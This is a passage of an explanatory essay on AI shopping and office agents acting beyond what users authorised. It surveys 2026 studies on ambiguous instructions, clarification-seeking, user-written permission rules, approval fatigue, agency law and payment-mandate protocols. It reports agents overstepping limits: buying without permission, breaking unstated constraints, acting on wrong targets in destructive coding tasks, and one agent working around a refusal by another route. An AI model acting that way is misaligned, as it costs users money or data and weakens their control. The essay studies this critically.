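| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

Every model improved, by 35 percentage points on average. The agents asked for confirmation in 32% of cases, up from 4%, but people had wanted it in 50%. The card also made them miss more purchases the person would have allowed, and the share rose from 15% to 36%.

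The cards came from the same judgements that the researchers used for scoring, so this experiment tests whether a model can follow a good policy, not whether a buyer could write one. There is separate evidence that rules written by users protect them less well than approving each action does.

The card also worked less reliably than a price ceiling, which the models almost never broke. A model can follow a ceiling by comparing two numbers, while a card can contain several rules that conflict. Some of the remaining purchases may not be disobedience, because a short card can't reproduce every judgement a person made.

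### When nobody mentions the restriction

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 ordinary computer tasks, such as compiling a sales report or finding a meeting time, each with one complete set of instructions and six incomplete ones. In each incomplete set, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The constraints are mostly rules about which files and tools the agent must leave alone.

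They ran five models in each of four *harnesses*, the software around a model that passes it instructions and carries out its actions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. They scored whether the agent finished the task separately from whether it kept to the constraints. The constraints always came from the complete version, even if the agent had never seen them.

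| Version of the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | Not compared here |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

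Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 percentage points but compliance by 73.0, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Users notice when a goal is unclear because the agent often can't finish, but an agent without a constraint can finish the job as usual. When the constraints were missing, every run that finished the task broke at least one of them.

In the meeting task behind that last result, the complete instructions prohibited protected profiles, and one tool's description warned that it would open private information the agent didn't need. The "missing" version removed both warnings and also told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A human assistant given that instruction would probably have had actual authority to open the profile. The 4.7% therefore shows how completely the agents' restraint had depended on the warnings,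 not that they defied anyone.

The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test of judgement. In the meeting task, the instructions still prohibited the agent from retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions presented the protected files as part of the final submission. Agents kept to the constraints in just under half of these runs.

The agents seldom asked about a missing goal or unclear constraints. Nobody answered the questions they did ask, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by substituting the results the same system achieved with complete instructions. They estimated that answers would have raised completion by 24.2 percentage points when the goal was missing, but compliance by only about 4.5 points when the constraints were unclear, mainly because so few agents had asked anything.

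How often an agent asked also depended on its harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs on average across the incomplete versions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The same DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, another of the harnesses. A buyer therefore can't tell how readily a shopping agent will ask just from knowing which model it uses.

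A user may also be unable to spot a violation by inspecting the result. When analysing website logs, one model produced identical reports in runs where it had opened secret security material and runs where it had not. Similarly, a toner cartridge looks the same whether or not the agent accepted a subscription to get it.

### What makes an agent ask?

An unclear instruction poses a different danger when the agent can delete things. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied software maintenance tasks such as removing old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions, varying how clearly each version stated the action and identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran the resulting 2,208 prompts on five combinations of model and coding agent. They switched off the usual requests for confirmation, so only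 the agent's own judgement could make it stop.

Agents made the most mistakes when the target was unclear. When the instruction named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest description of the target, that fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of these runs the agent acted on the wrong thing. Agents could often work out the intended action if they knew the target. Vague wording about the action reduced correct runs less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

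"The usual toner" is an unclear target in an office with two printers. On this evidence, an agent is more likely to misjudge which cartridge the manager meant than whether "reorder" means buy.

Ji and colleagues report that in runs where the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% crossed at least one boundary, depending on the combination. The abstract leaves out the restriction to those runs. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, which is still high for tasks that can destroy data.

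Agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but did not consistently ask more as the action became less clear. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake would have affected a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent with an unclear target can see several candidates and ask which one the user meant, while an agent facing a dangerous action has no such obvious question to ask. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it would fit the shopping study, in which a final sale often failed to stop an agent with a permissive instruction.

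If the same pattern holds for purchases, an agent that finds two cartridges might ask which one the office uses. It would be less likely to ask whether the manager minds an irreversible order or a $25 charge, although those are the details that lead to disputes over authority.

Systems again differed widely. DeepSeek-V4 asked the user a question in 1.7% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, the company's own coding tool. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but 10.5% in another, where it more often stopped after a plan or trial run without asking anything. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference.

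DeepSeek-V4 also did the right thing most often, in 36.8% of all runs. But it acted on the wrong target most often as well, in 31.8%, because it acted in 83.0% of runs, far more than the others. A provider that chose its agent by the number of successful tasks would therefore have picked the one that guesses most often.

These tasks leave out some of what a real engineer would know, and each has a single correct action, so the scoring may penalise a sensible alternative. An agent buying for an office could also use the office's order history to answer some questions that the agents in this test had to guess at.

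### Written limits and unwritten ones

Agents in the shopping study almost never broke a stated price ceiling, and agents in the office tasks had 98.7% compliance when the instructions were complete. But they often exceeded limits the user hadn't stated, and seldom asked. The software study fits this pattern less well, because about a third of the agents' actions were wrong even when the instructions named the target exactly. However, some of those instructions were vague about the action, and others involved shared systems where a correct change could easily affect more than it should.

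Agents do act on some expectations that their instructions leave out. In the shopping study, the more cautious models refused an unexplained bargain from an unrated seller whichever instruction they were given, although none of the instructions required it. Most people recognise that kind of offer as a possible scam, so a model can learn to avoid it from what people in general write, but it can't learn from that writing that a particular manager dislikes paying for overnight delivery.

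Agents that only answer questions have a similar weakness. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave research agents incomplete queries and found that the agents usually didn't notice the gap. When the agents did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. This wastes some of a report reader's time, but a shopping agent that does the same may spend money.

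Newer models may do better than those tested. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5.6 models but used the more recent GPT-6 Astra to polish their paper. None of the three groups observed real buyers spending their own money, so their percentages don't predict how many actual orders will go wrong.

Many of the agents in these experiments nevertheless behaved as though anything not prohibited was allowed, which conflicts with the rule from *Kingston v. Kincaid* that silence is not permission. Such an agent could treat the office manager's $500 limit on supplies more as permission for any toner order below $500 than as a safeguard against extreme mistakes.

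## When should an agent ask, and can users settle the gaps with standing rules?

An agent that asks about every gap saves the buyer little work, but one that never asks will sometimes buy the wrong thing. The simplest rule is that the agent should ask if *p × L > c*, where *p* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the burden of the interruption on the buyer. A buyer deciding whether to write an extra clause makes much the same comparison, but the agent makes it later, when it already knows, for example, that the usual cartridge is out of stock.

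Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 15% chance the office manager would reject the substitute, and that a question costs the manager $2 in time and attention. If the substitute is a final sale and a wrong one wastes $60, buying without asking has an expected cost of $9, so the agent should ask. If the office can return a wrong cartridge for $8 in postage and trouble, the expected cost is only $1.20, so the agent should buy. A fixed confidence threshold works badly here because the agent is 85% confident in both cases, so it would ask both times with a threshold of 90% and neither time with a threshold of 80%.

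This calculation is reliable only if the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent that puts the chance of error at 3% when it is really 15% will calculate an expected loss of $1.80 on the final-sale cartridge and buy it. Such mistakes are a realistic concern because, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) notes, agents tend to be overconfident. An agent can also lose the user's trust. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 30 participants whose trust fell sharply after an agent once acted with the wrong degree of independence, even though its work was correct. Trust didn't necessarily recover when the agent went back to behaving as they wanted.

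*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version of the calculation. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and works out the expected value of the best action it could take now. It then works out the average value of the best action it could take after hearing each possible answer. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks the question when its value exceeds *c*.

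Unlike the simple inequality, this takes account of a safe alternative. Suppose the agent could also wait for the usual cartridge, which would cost the office $5 in inconvenience if the manager would have been happy with the substitute. There is an 85% chance of that, so waiting costs $4.25 on average. That is less than the $9 risk of buying, so an agent that couldn't ask should wait. Asking therefore saves $4.25, not $9. That is still more than the $2 a question costs, but it wouldn't be if the inconvenience were only $2, because waiting would then cost $1.70 on average.

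Dong and colleagues tried this with two older models on flight choices, on a simulated shop with details removed from the requests, and on guessing games about animals and diseases. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. In one example, the agent kept asking about a disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. But in one series of tests, the method did worse than the alternatives at the two highest penalties for asking. At the highest penalty, the best policy was to ask nothing and score zero, but the agent kept asking and scored −0.96.

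### When no answer would change the purchase

An agent can sometimes act without knowing what the buyer prefers. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) say the agent should act if at least one action is acceptable under every preference the buyer might have. If the request is feasible under each of those preferences but no single action suits them all, the agent should ask. If nothing can satisfy the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

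Suppose the agent can't tell whether the manager cares more about speed or price. If the cartridge that arrives soonest is also the cheapest, the agent can buy it without asking. If it costs $25 more than the cheapest, the agent has to ask. If the manager wants a cartridge by tomorrow for under $70 and there isn't one, the agent should say that it can get one tomorrow for $80 or on Thursday for $68. Asking about speed and price in general won't help.

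This condition doesn't account for how likely each preference is. An agent following it would ask even if there were only a 1% chance that the manager minded the difference, whereas the cost calculation would often let it buy without asking. The two tests work well together because an agent can first discard questions whose answers wouldn't change the purchase, then check whether the rest are worth the interruption.

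Li and colleagues tested models on 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. Each puzzle was paired with another that had the same kind of uncertainty. The model had enough information to act in one, but needed to ask or propose a change in the other. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of the puzzles and got both puzzles right in 85.6% of the pairs.

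Most of the mistakes were needless interventions. Astra made 303 of its 321 errors in puzzles where it should have acted, and Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors in the same kind of puzzle. Since these made up half the puzzles, Astra failed to act in about 14% of them, and failed to intervene in under 1% of the puzzles that required it.

This looks like the reverse of the shopping and office experiments, in which many agents went ahead without asking. The setting probably explains much of the difference. In the puzzles, the model chose from a list of answers that included asking, but an agent halfway through a checkout has to notice by itself that there is something to ask. The puzzles also had exact solutions and only one kind of uncertainty at a time, whereas the toner order had three gaps.

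One result suggests that agents could improve easily by writing down their evidence. On a subset of the puzzles, Astra got both members of a pair right 85.7% of the time with the original instructions, and 89.2% when the instructions spelled out exactly what an answer must contain. The rate rose to 95.2% when Astra also had to write down its evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. A shopping agent could likewise list the cartridge it would buy for a manager in a hurry and the one it would buy for a thrifty manager, and skip the question if they are the same.

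### Choosing the question

An agent that decides to ask must also choose which question to ask. A common way to compare questions is by *expected information gain*, the amount by which a question should reduce the agent's uncertainty on average. Uncertainty here means *entropy*, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits.

Suppose the office has two printers, A and B, and the manager might want either the printer maker's own cartridge or a compatible one. If all four combinations are equally likely, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking "Which printer is it for?" leaves two combinations, or 1 bit, whatever the answer, so the agent gains 1 bit. Asking "Do you want the maker's own cartridge for printer A?" identifies the cartridge if the answer is yes, but three times out of four the answer is no and three combinations remain. That leaves 1.19 bits on average, a gain of 0.81.

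Information gain doesn't measure what is at stake. If two regular suppliers sell the same cartridge at the same price and the agent has no idea which one the manager would pick, asking gains a full bit of information but saves nothing. The final-sale substitute has a 15% chance of being rejected, so asking about it gains only 0.61 bits, yet the question is worth several dollars. Information gain is therefore better for choosing among questions about something that matters than for deciding whether it matters.

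Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on another agent's behalf. The reward for each question was how much the exchange raised the model's estimated probability of the user's true goal. Asking nothing earned zero, so the model did better to stay silent than to ask a question that only added noise.

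They tested it on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with simulated users. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. An ordinary model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. In a separate test, allowing a moderate number of questions raised the average success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but with more questions it levelled off or fell.

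Success rates were low mostly because the tasks were hard for the agents. One agent succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague requests and only 18% when it had the full request from the start. Training also required the user's true goal, which a shop normally doesn't know.

Telling a model to ask when necessary isn't enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that, in tests on financial tables, a model free to choose whether to ask requested clarification on 41% of the clear queries and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. After training, the paper's version requested it on 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones.

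Some doubts call for more research instead of a question. An agent that isn't sure whether a cartridge fits the printer should read the listing again, and one that isn't sure whether the manager would accept another brand should ask. Matsnev has agents score their doubt about the next step separately from their doubt about the request. In a simulated shop where half the requests left out important details, all five models tested were better at picking the requests that needed a question with these two scores than with a single confidence score.

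### What happened when people wrote their own rules

If questions are a burden, buyers might do better to answer them once, in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, 11 of which the day's goals required, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's bank transactions.

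Yan calls those seven overreach because nobody had asked for them, which doesn't show that the person would have refused them. Someone who likes travel insurance, for example, may be glad that the assistant suggested it.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight through and sending ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and looking at private information. Five harmless actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

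| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

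Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For spending money, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule. They approved the lounge pass in 61% of prompts, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve every action.

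It isn't clear why they said yes so often. The people who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 20-point gap counts every participant and every overreaching action, including those a "never" rule blocked. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan didn't ask them why. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

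The study has other limits. No real money was at stake, and people took about 11 minutes to complete it. Yan also recruited some people directly into the group with rules after random assignment had ended. Excluding them widened the gap to 25 points but left only 16 people in that group.

Participants also often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulation, Yan had asked them about similar actions. In the group with rules, 56 prompts were for overreaching actions that the person had said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or may just have clicked. Either way, a rule that an office manager writes in January may not show what the manager would want in June.

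### Rules narrow enough to decide something

Part of the problem was that Yan's categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "allow" would let the assistant buy both and "never" would leave the person without a ride. Choosing "ask" is sensible when neither of the others fits. But the broad categories don't explain the rules on private information. The day's goals never required any, so "never" wouldn't have interfered with them, yet 23 of 35 people, who didn't know in advance what the assistant would try to do, still chose "ask".

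A narrower rule can reduce both questions and mistakes. Suppose the office orders toner 50 times and the usual cartridge is out of stock for five of the orders. The substitute is returnable for three of those orders and final sale for the other two. The costs are the same as before.

| Rule on substitutes | Expected cost over 50 orders |
|---|---|
| Always ask | 5 × $2 = $10.00 |
| Always allow | 3 × $1.20 + 2 × $9 = $21.60 |
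| Allow if returnable, otherwise ask | 3 × $1.20 + 2 × $2 = $7.60 |

The last rule is the easiest to add, since it takes only one more clause. It also depends on a fact that software can usually check on the product page, unlike a rule about substitutes that are "good enough".

People seem more willing to commit to rules like this. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns each approval into a choice of limited rules. When an agent wants to email a report, for example, the user can permit future emails with certain attachments to certain people, instead of all future emails. The 16 participants granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often when they could limit it, and 15 preferred the new tool. On 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, the tool let through 98.3% of the harmless steps and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had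 allowed. The sample was small and the tasks involved files, email and other software tools, but the result fits Yan's suspicion that broad categories discourage firm decisions.

Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules itself, based on what a user keeps approving. If the manager has approved the same supplier six times, the agent could offer to stop asking about that supplier. But six approvals may not show a preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. A rule based on such approvals would make them permanent, so the agent should at least show the manager the proposed rule and what the agent would have bought under it.

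### The case for fewer prompts

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people see so many requests for approval that they stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the largest figures on it, from the company's coding agent. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval, so they are capable of saying no.

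Anthropic also had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session.

The company published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. People are likely to take more care with their own money. But the artificial conditions are unlikely to explain the decline over a session, because they were the same at the start.

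Badly written approval requests make fatigue worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched approvals off, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. The shopping equivalent is a button marked "Approve order: $105" that doesn't mention the new seller or the overnight charge.

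These findings seem to contradict Yan's, because the people who reviewed every action in that study blocked the most overreach. But they saw only 18 requests, in plain language, over a couple of minutes. The automated systems also worked differently. Anthropic's check blocks a risky command itself, whereas Yan's flagged all seven overreaching actions and left the decision to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If Yan's system had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

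An automated check is best at catching things that almost nobody wants, such as a command that wipes a database or an order from a fraudulent shop. It can't determine whether this manager would pay $25 for overnight delivery, because sensible managers differ on that. The pre-purchase check that Shimizu and colleagues tested has the same limitation.

### The case for checking more often

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that most agents ask too late. An agent that shows its work only at the end may have built everything on an early mistake. Their method schedules checks to minimise the user's expected time. A check takes a few seconds, but a user who discovers a mistake late has to search through the steps for the first error, then wait while the agent redoes everything after it. In their shopping task, each of eight steps had an 87.5% chance of being right,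 so the chance of getting all eight right was only about 34%.

In one study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent both with scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks reduced the time per task by 13.5% on average and by 17.4% for shopping, where the agent's error was failing to replace an out-of-stock item. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (39 of 48) preferred the scheduled checks.

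The conditions favoured checking because six of each person's seven tasks contained an error. The method would schedule fewer checks for a more reliable agent. One participant wanted frequent checks when planning a trip but only a final one when adding groceries to a cart. The method also accounts for lost time but no other loss. For a purchase, the most important check comes just before payment, because the agent can repeat a wrong search but may be unable to reverse a final sale.

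The two cases can be reconciled, because the evidence on fatigue is about dozens of small requests, while Zhou and colleagues recommend a few well-placed checks. An agent can make one such check just before it places an order. Suppose that asking about the new seller would save an expected $1.50 and asking about overnight delivery would save $1.25. Neither question alone is worth a $2 interruption, but a single message covering both would save $2.75. The agent could write: "The usual toner is out of stock. I can get a compatible one from a new seller tomorrow for $105, including $25 for delivery, or the usual one on Thursday for $70. Which would you like?" The manager's reply would settle all three gaps in the toner order.

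Such a message is closer to a plan than to a request for permission, and Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often. This is encouraging, but plans and commands differ in many ways, so it doesn't prove that the format makes people pay attention. The dollar figures also assume that every interruption costs the same. If the fiftieth question gets less attention than the first, each unnecessary question makes later answers less reliable, and an agent that counts only the $2 will ask too often.

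### Is a hurried approval consent?

Suppose the manager is busy and clicks "yes" on a request to approve the $105 order without reading it. Under § 2.02 of the Restatement, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words and conduct. A click is conduct, and the test doesn't require the principal to have thought carefully about it. If the request clearly showed the substitute, the new seller and the delivery charge, a court would probably treat the order as authorised. By the same reasoning, Yan's participants authorised the travel insurance they approved, although the study counts it as overreach.

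The manager has a better argument if the approval request left out something important. Approving "toner, $105" doesn't clearly show that the manager agreed to buy from an unfamiliar seller. The agent or its provider also chose the request's wording, and in *Kinnear v. Powell* the judges were less willing to protect brokers who had written the ambiguous phrase themselves.

The outcome is less certain when the request was clear but the agent had good reason to think nobody had read it. If the manager had approved 60 requests in an hour, the last 20 within a second each, a human assistant who saw this might doubt that the sixty-first "yes" meant much. A provider whose own research shows that attention drops sharply after 50 requests would find it awkward to argue that it relied on the click. But a buyer who clicks without looking has also chosen to take a risk, and courts may be reluctant to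 reward that.

The timing of the approval could matter too. Ratification requires knowledge of the relevant facts, so a hurried approval after the purchase should count for less than the same approval before it. Neither argument would necessarily help against the seller, who sees only an order and a valid card.

A refusal can also be unclear. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. If the manager says no to one unfamiliar toner seller, software that applies the refusal only to that shop might order from another unfamiliar seller soon afterwards, which a sensible human assistant wouldn't do.

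### What if nobody answers?

An unanswered question should normally leave the agent with whatever authority it had before it asked. If the instruction already covered the purchase and the agent asked only out of courtesy, it can go ahead. If the agent asked because it wasn't sure that it could buy a substitute, the manager's silence gives it no further authority, since the manager has conveyed no wish about the substitute. Similarly, the merchants in *Kingston v. Kincaid* couldn't treat a lack of instructions as permission.

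Asking can even weaken the agent's position if it then acts without an answer. An agent that picks one of two meanings in good faith has some protection under *Ireland v Livingston*, but one that wrote "did you mean printer A or printer B?" and then guessed has left a record that it saw the ambiguity and knew whom to ask. Agents should still ask, but they need a plan for when no reply comes. Usually they can keep the order ready and wait, unless the delay would do serious harm.

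The buyer can also decide beforehand what the agent should do without a reply. "If I don't reply by five, get the closest match under $90" authorises the purchase once five o'clock passes with no answer. Yan suggests a similar arrangement for actions that the user can reverse, in which the agent goes ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. A manager who chose this setting has agreed to it in advance, but one who never opened the settings page has agreed to much less and might not see the countdown at all. The countdown would suit the substitute that the office can return for $8, which the agent could reasonably have bought without asking. For the $60 final sale, the agent should wait for an answer.

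## How can anyone prove afterwards what the buyer authorised?

If the office manager disputes the toner order, much depends on what the instruction said, whether the agent asked a question and how the manager replied. But no single party holds all the evidence. The manager has a memory of the instruction and perhaps a chat history. According to FBT Gibbons, the provider may have the prompts, the settings and a trace of the agent's steps, the seller has its order and delivery records, and the payment company has data on how it approved the charge.

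Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent access to the shop account weeks earlier, and that access still works at the checkout regardless of the new instruction. The provider doesn't pass the instruction not to buy to the shop or the payment service.

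FBT Gibbons lists five things a useful record would have to show: what the user told the agent, which settings applied at that moment, why the agent chose this option over others, what terms the seller presented, and how the payment was approved. The payment record is often the most complete, so it is likely to come up first. The firm expects the party with the best records to control how everyone else sees the dispute. For the toner, that would probably be the seller, who can produce an order and a delivery slip, while the manager is relying on memory of the instruction.

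### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to give these parties better records. The current version is 0.2, and development will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords.

AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer signs a record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed the record. AP2 also uses *hashes*, which are short codes calculated from a record. Changing the delivery charge from $25 to $35 would produce a different hash, so one record can include the hash of another to show that the two belong together.

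The main records are two *mandates*, one for the goods and one for the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who creates each record and who may be able to produce it later.

| Record | Who signs it | What it contains | Who may have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Seller | The basket and its price | Provider, seller |
| Checkout Mandate | User, or the agent within limits the user approved | The seller's signed checkout and its hash | Provider, seller |
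| Payment Mandate | User, or the agent within limits the user approved | Payee, amount, card and the hash of the checkout | Provider, wallet, card network, payment processor |
| Checkout Receipt | Seller | Whether the seller accepted the order, and an order number | Provider, seller |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Whether the payment succeeded, and a payment number | Provider, wallet, card network, payment processor |

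Suppose first that the manager is at the desk. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a checkout for it. The agent sends the details to a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, so that the model can't change what the manager sees. The manager approves the basket, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate before releasing a payment token, and the seller checks the Checkout Mandate against its own basket before taking the money. AP2 concedes that an ordinary online checkout can often work just as well here, because the user is looking at the final basket anyway.

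If the manager will be away, they approve a set of limits beforehand. These are *open* mandates, because no basket exists yet. The agent later finds an offer, uses its own key to sign *closed* mandates for that basket, and sends them with the open ones. The seller and the wallet must check the order against the limits and reject it if it breaks any.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits that software can check, such as a list of sellers, a list of acceptable product codes, a maximum price and a range of dates. In its worked example, the user approves one pair of gold sneakers in one size from one shop, for up to $200, and the approval expires after an hour. The agent buys them for $199.

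A toner mandate could be equally narrow, with the usual cartridge's product code, the regular supplier and a maximum of $80. The disputed order would have broken all three limits, because it had a different product code, came from a different seller and totalled $105. The agent would have had to go back to the manager.

But AP2 doesn't require any particular limit, and the agent drafts the limits itself. An agent that understood "reorder the usual printer toner" as a broad request could have proposed only a $500 maximum, and a busy manager might well have approved it. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants.

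AP2 also has no standard limit for delivery speed, delivery charges or the right to return goods. Companies can define new limits, but a seller whose system doesn't recognise one must treat it as not met. The seller can then ask for the user's direct approval. It can do the same if the request doesn't name a specific product. These rules are sensible for a case like the toner order, because they let the seller ask the user about some gaps in the instructions before anyone pays.

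### Mastercard, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe

Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, is the most similar to Google's, and the two companies developed it together. Mastercard describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to do. The FIDO Alliance says it links the consumer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction, after the consumer has used a biometric check to confirm that they intend to pay. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs the identity part, which lasts about a year, and the user signs the instructions. These "instructions" seem to be limits, such as a range of amounts, more than the words the user typed.

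Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, starts from the problem that nobody in a transaction can verify that the agent's actions reflect the user's wishes. It offers evidence that the actions were within the scope the user delegated, but an action can be within that scope and still not be what the user wanted.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with identity. It lets a seller's server check that a request comes from the agent it claims to come from, whereas AP2 is also meant to convey what the user authorised (Agentic Payment Research, *Protocol Deep Dive*). Visa has since released a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol (Adams, *Payment giants battle the fear factor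 in agentic commerce*, 2026). Such a protocol would help against impostors, but not in the toner dispute, where nobody doubts which agent placed the order.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol two weeks after AP2. It connects a chatbot to a seller's checkout and gives the seller a token to charge. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* presents the two protocols as competitors. But OpenAI shelved its in-chat checkout in early 2026, and Wagman notes that the company's newer ChatGPT Wallet still requires the user to approve every purchase. For now, that approval is probably better evidence of what the buyer authorised than a limit set in advance.

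### What a signed record can settle

A complete set of AP2 records for the toner order would show which user credential or provider vouched for the approval, which limits applied, and exactly what basket the agent bought. In the documentation's example, the seller's signed checkout also includes the shipping and return policies. A seller couldn't add a monthly subscription to the basket afterwards and claim that the office had agreed to it, because the hashes would no longer match.

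The signatures wouldn't show what "usual" meant. AP2 defines no field for the user's own words, so the record starts with the agent's version of them. If the approved list included the substitute's product code, the manager would struggle to argue that the agent wasn't authorised to buy it. If the only limit was $500, the record would confirm only the undisputed fact that the order cost less than that.

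The record also can't show whether the substitute was acceptable unless someone addressed that beforehand. Wagman notes more generally that a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent read the user's preferences correctly or was free of outside incentives. She would add to the mandate the user's priorities, the trade-offs they would accept, and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Software could easily check that last condition. Priorities are harder to check, because "speed matters more than price" doesn't specify whether speed is worth $25.

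Even a spending limit can be recorded wrongly. AP2's documentation requires maximum amounts to be whole numbers of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A developer who copied that example could create a limit of about a dollar, or one that the seller's system rejects.

### Do the records form a chain?

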